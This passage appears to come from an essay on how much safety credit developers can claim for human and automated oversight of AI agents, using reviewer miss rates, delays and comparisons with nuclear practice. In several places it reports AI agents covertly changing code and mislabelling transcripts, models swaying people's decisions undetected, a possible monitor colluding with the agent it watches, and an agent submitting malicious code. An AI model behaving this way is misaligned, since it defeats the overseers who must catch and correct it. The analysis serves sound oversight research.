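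Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. Anthropic argues that a model that tried to cause harm once would probably try again, which would give its monitors several chances to notice. Those extra chances help if a monitor misses attempts at random, but a monitor that cannot detect a particular kind of attack may miss every attempt for the same reason.

To test the reliability of its monitoring, Anthropic planted records of five simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. By the calculation used for simulator trials, that stage's true success rate could be as low as 34 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The test ended when the records were ready for a researcher, so it did not measure whether the researcher would recognise the danger. Anthropic states that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model.

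### Two reviewers and 10,000 requests

The premises about staffing, independence and trials affect one another, as this example with invented numbers shows. An agent makes 10,000 consequential requests a day, such as payments or changes to live software, and one of them is harmful. Two reviewers examine every request before it takes effect, and either can refuse it. Each reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful requests.

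If the reviewers are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If they are highly dependent, on the scale that nuclear analysts use:

0.1 × (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.055, or 5.5%

With 365 harmful requests a year, one reviewer would let through about 37. Two independent reviewers would let through about 4, or one every 100 days. Two highly dependent reviewers would let through 20, or one every 18 days, because the second catches only half as many of the first reviewer's misses as an independent reviewer would.

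The assumed miss rate is optimistic. A person who checked all 10,000 requests in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. At 30 seconds each, a complete review would take 83 hours, so a team of about 11 people would have to do the work of each reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Two independent reviewers who did no better would let through about three-quarters of them.

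False alarms add to the strain. If each reviewer independently and wrongly refused 1 per cent of safe requests, together they would refuse about 199 safe requests a day. The people who handle refusals would learn that nearly all refusals are mistakes, and might start to overrule them without much thought.

The developer can at least test whether its reviewers are independent. It could plant 300 harmful requests, ten a day for a month, after making sure that none can take effect. About 3 should get past both reviewers if the reviewers are independent, and 16 or 17 if they are highly dependent. The planted requests may also make the reviewers more alert, but a developer that wants credit for that alertness would have to keep planting them.

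### When harm follows within seconds

Now suppose the agent acts immediately, harm follows five seconds later, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds. All 365 harmful requests succeed, whether the reviewers would have missed 1 per cent or 5.5 per cent. The reviewers might prevent a repeat, but a safety case cannot credit them with preventing the first harm.

The developer could make the reviewers useful again by holding each request for at least ten minutes and releasing it only after both approve. If requests went ahead automatically after ten minutes, the protection would disappear whenever the reviewers fell behind. In its advice on AI in control rooms, ONR rejects that kind of default for a similar reason.

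The delay would add more than three hours to a task with 20 consequential steps that each depend on the last. It would provide more time but wouldn't reduce the work, so the developer would still need the same teams.

An automatic stop could act within a second. With no reviewers, it would let through about 37 harmful requests a year if it blocked 90 per cent of them. The next table compares the options.

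| Arrangement | Harmful requests that succeed in a year |
|---|---|
| Agent acts at once, two people review afterwards | 365 |
| Automatic stop alone | 37 |
| Enforced delay, two highly dependent reviewers | 20 |
| Enforced delay, two independent reviewers | 4 |
| Automatic stop and delay, with reviewers highly dependent on each other but independent of the stop | 2 |
| Automatic stop and delay, with high dependence throughout | 11 |

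The automatic stop works as well as one careful reviewer who checks every request, and it costs far less. Adding people helps most if they catch requests that the stop fails to block, so trials of these people should include such requests.

Delaying only irreversible actions would take less staff time. If 200 of the 10,000 requests were irreversible, two people could each spend five minutes reviewing every one, which would take about 33 hours of work a day in total. The rest would pass through the automatic stop and be reviewed afterwards. The developer would depend on sorting the requests correctly, because a harmful action wrongly labelled as reversible would skip the review beforehand.

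### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor designer can start from a list of faults, many of which have happened, but AI developers have no agreed list. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's published risk categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. A developer can still claim that people will catch a specified failure, such as an agent sending customer data to an outside server, but has much less basis for claiming that they will catch failures in general.

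AI models also change faster than control rooms. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next, and a risk report can already be out of date when it is published. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. A nuclear licensee reviews its evidence when it changes a display, and a developer should likewise repeat its reviewer trials when a new model makes different mistakes or hides them better.

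The most serious difference is that an AI system may influence the people who oversee it. A faulty gauge can mislead a crew, but it does not adjust its reading to what the crew will believe. Barrett and colleagues report that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to affect later outcomes. Nuclear error probabilities do not account for equipment that does this, so the nuclear limits may be too lenient for such systems.

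Other differences make human oversight easier to credit for AI than for nuclear plants. Staff can often restore a deleted file or undo a change to code, so catching the mistake a day later may be soon enough. But they cannot recall data that has reached an outsider, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats the consequences that remain after restoration as a separate problem. A developer who relies on reversibility should therefore claim it for an action's effects as well as for the action itself.

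AI developers can also easily replay recorded work, so they can show their reviewers hundreds of planted failures and test several teams on the same cases. A nuclear licensee cannot put its crews through thousands of simulated accidents. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who catch 90 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Detecting a small loss of skill would require more cases or longer intervals between tests.

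AI monitors are another advantage because they work quickly and do not get tired. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 6 per cent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgement as increasingly the weak link in oversight and considers ways for AI to support it.

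A monitor built from a similar model may share the agent's blind spots or cooperate with it. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude and thinks collusion is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by methods that did not depend on the monitors' scores. They did not find many important problems that the monitors had missed. Reading transcripts chosen independently of the scores is a sensible test for shared failures, but tens of hours cover only a tiny part of what the models do.

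### Strict limits and useful systems

One response is to give human oversight no credit until the developer has substantiated every premise. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) supports a demanding standard. It calls arrangements that look like control but have little practical effect "fictional human oversight", and recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. Developers would set a minimum amount of review for critical decisions, give reviewers access to the original evidence, and decide in advance which failures would make them withdraw a system.

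Strict limits would also change what developers build. A company that can satisfy its safety case by adding an approval button has little reason to pay for an automatic stop. If the company gets no credit for the button without evidence that the review works, it has to improve the review or rely on another safeguard, much as the thirty-minute rule leads reactor designers to install larger tanks.

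The opposing argument is that such limits would block useful systems for little gain in safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Many of these systems probably cannot do much damage, and a full task analysis for each would be expensive. Delay can also be harmful, since an agent defending a network against an attack may be useless if it has to wait ten minutes for approval.

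*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. It recommends the more flexible approach of matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

Much of the objection no longer applies once credit is separated from permission to act, as it is for reactor operators. If an AI system would be acceptably safe with nobody watching, its developer needs no credit for oversight and can skip the analysis. The network agent could act at once if the developer showed that automatic limits on its actions were enough to keep it acceptably safe. The burden falls only on systems that need someone to intervene to be safe, and for those systems it seems justified.

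Relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable is harder to defend as a general rule. A good record is evidence of how the agent behaved under past conditions, but it gives little evidence of whether a reviewer would notice the agent's first serious failure. The reviewer may also be out of practice by then. A developer that relaxes approval should claim less credit for human reviewers unless new trials show that they still catch planted failures.

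A weakness of the strict position is that a company may remove unproven reviewers if they earn no credit, although some would have caught a real failure. The software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July 2026, for example, had not passed any validation trial. Nuclear plants keep many uncredited actions as further defence, and AI developers could likewise keep uncredited reviewers. They could also claim partial credit in a probabilistic analysis if trials showed, for example, that reviewers catch one failure in five.

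Strict limits on crediting human action do not justify trusting machines without evidence. An automatic monitor that replaces a human reviewer needs its own trials, including attacks designed to defeat it.

How much human review a system needs depends partly on how it is designed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 10,000 requests a day, the difference is 960 reviews.

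Strict limits therefore seem right for actions with severe and irreversible effects. For these, a developer should show that people have enough time and can catch the specified failure, or else rely on automatic protection. For actions that staff can fully undo, sampling and later review may be enough if someone has tested how quickly staff notice the damage and whether they can repair it.
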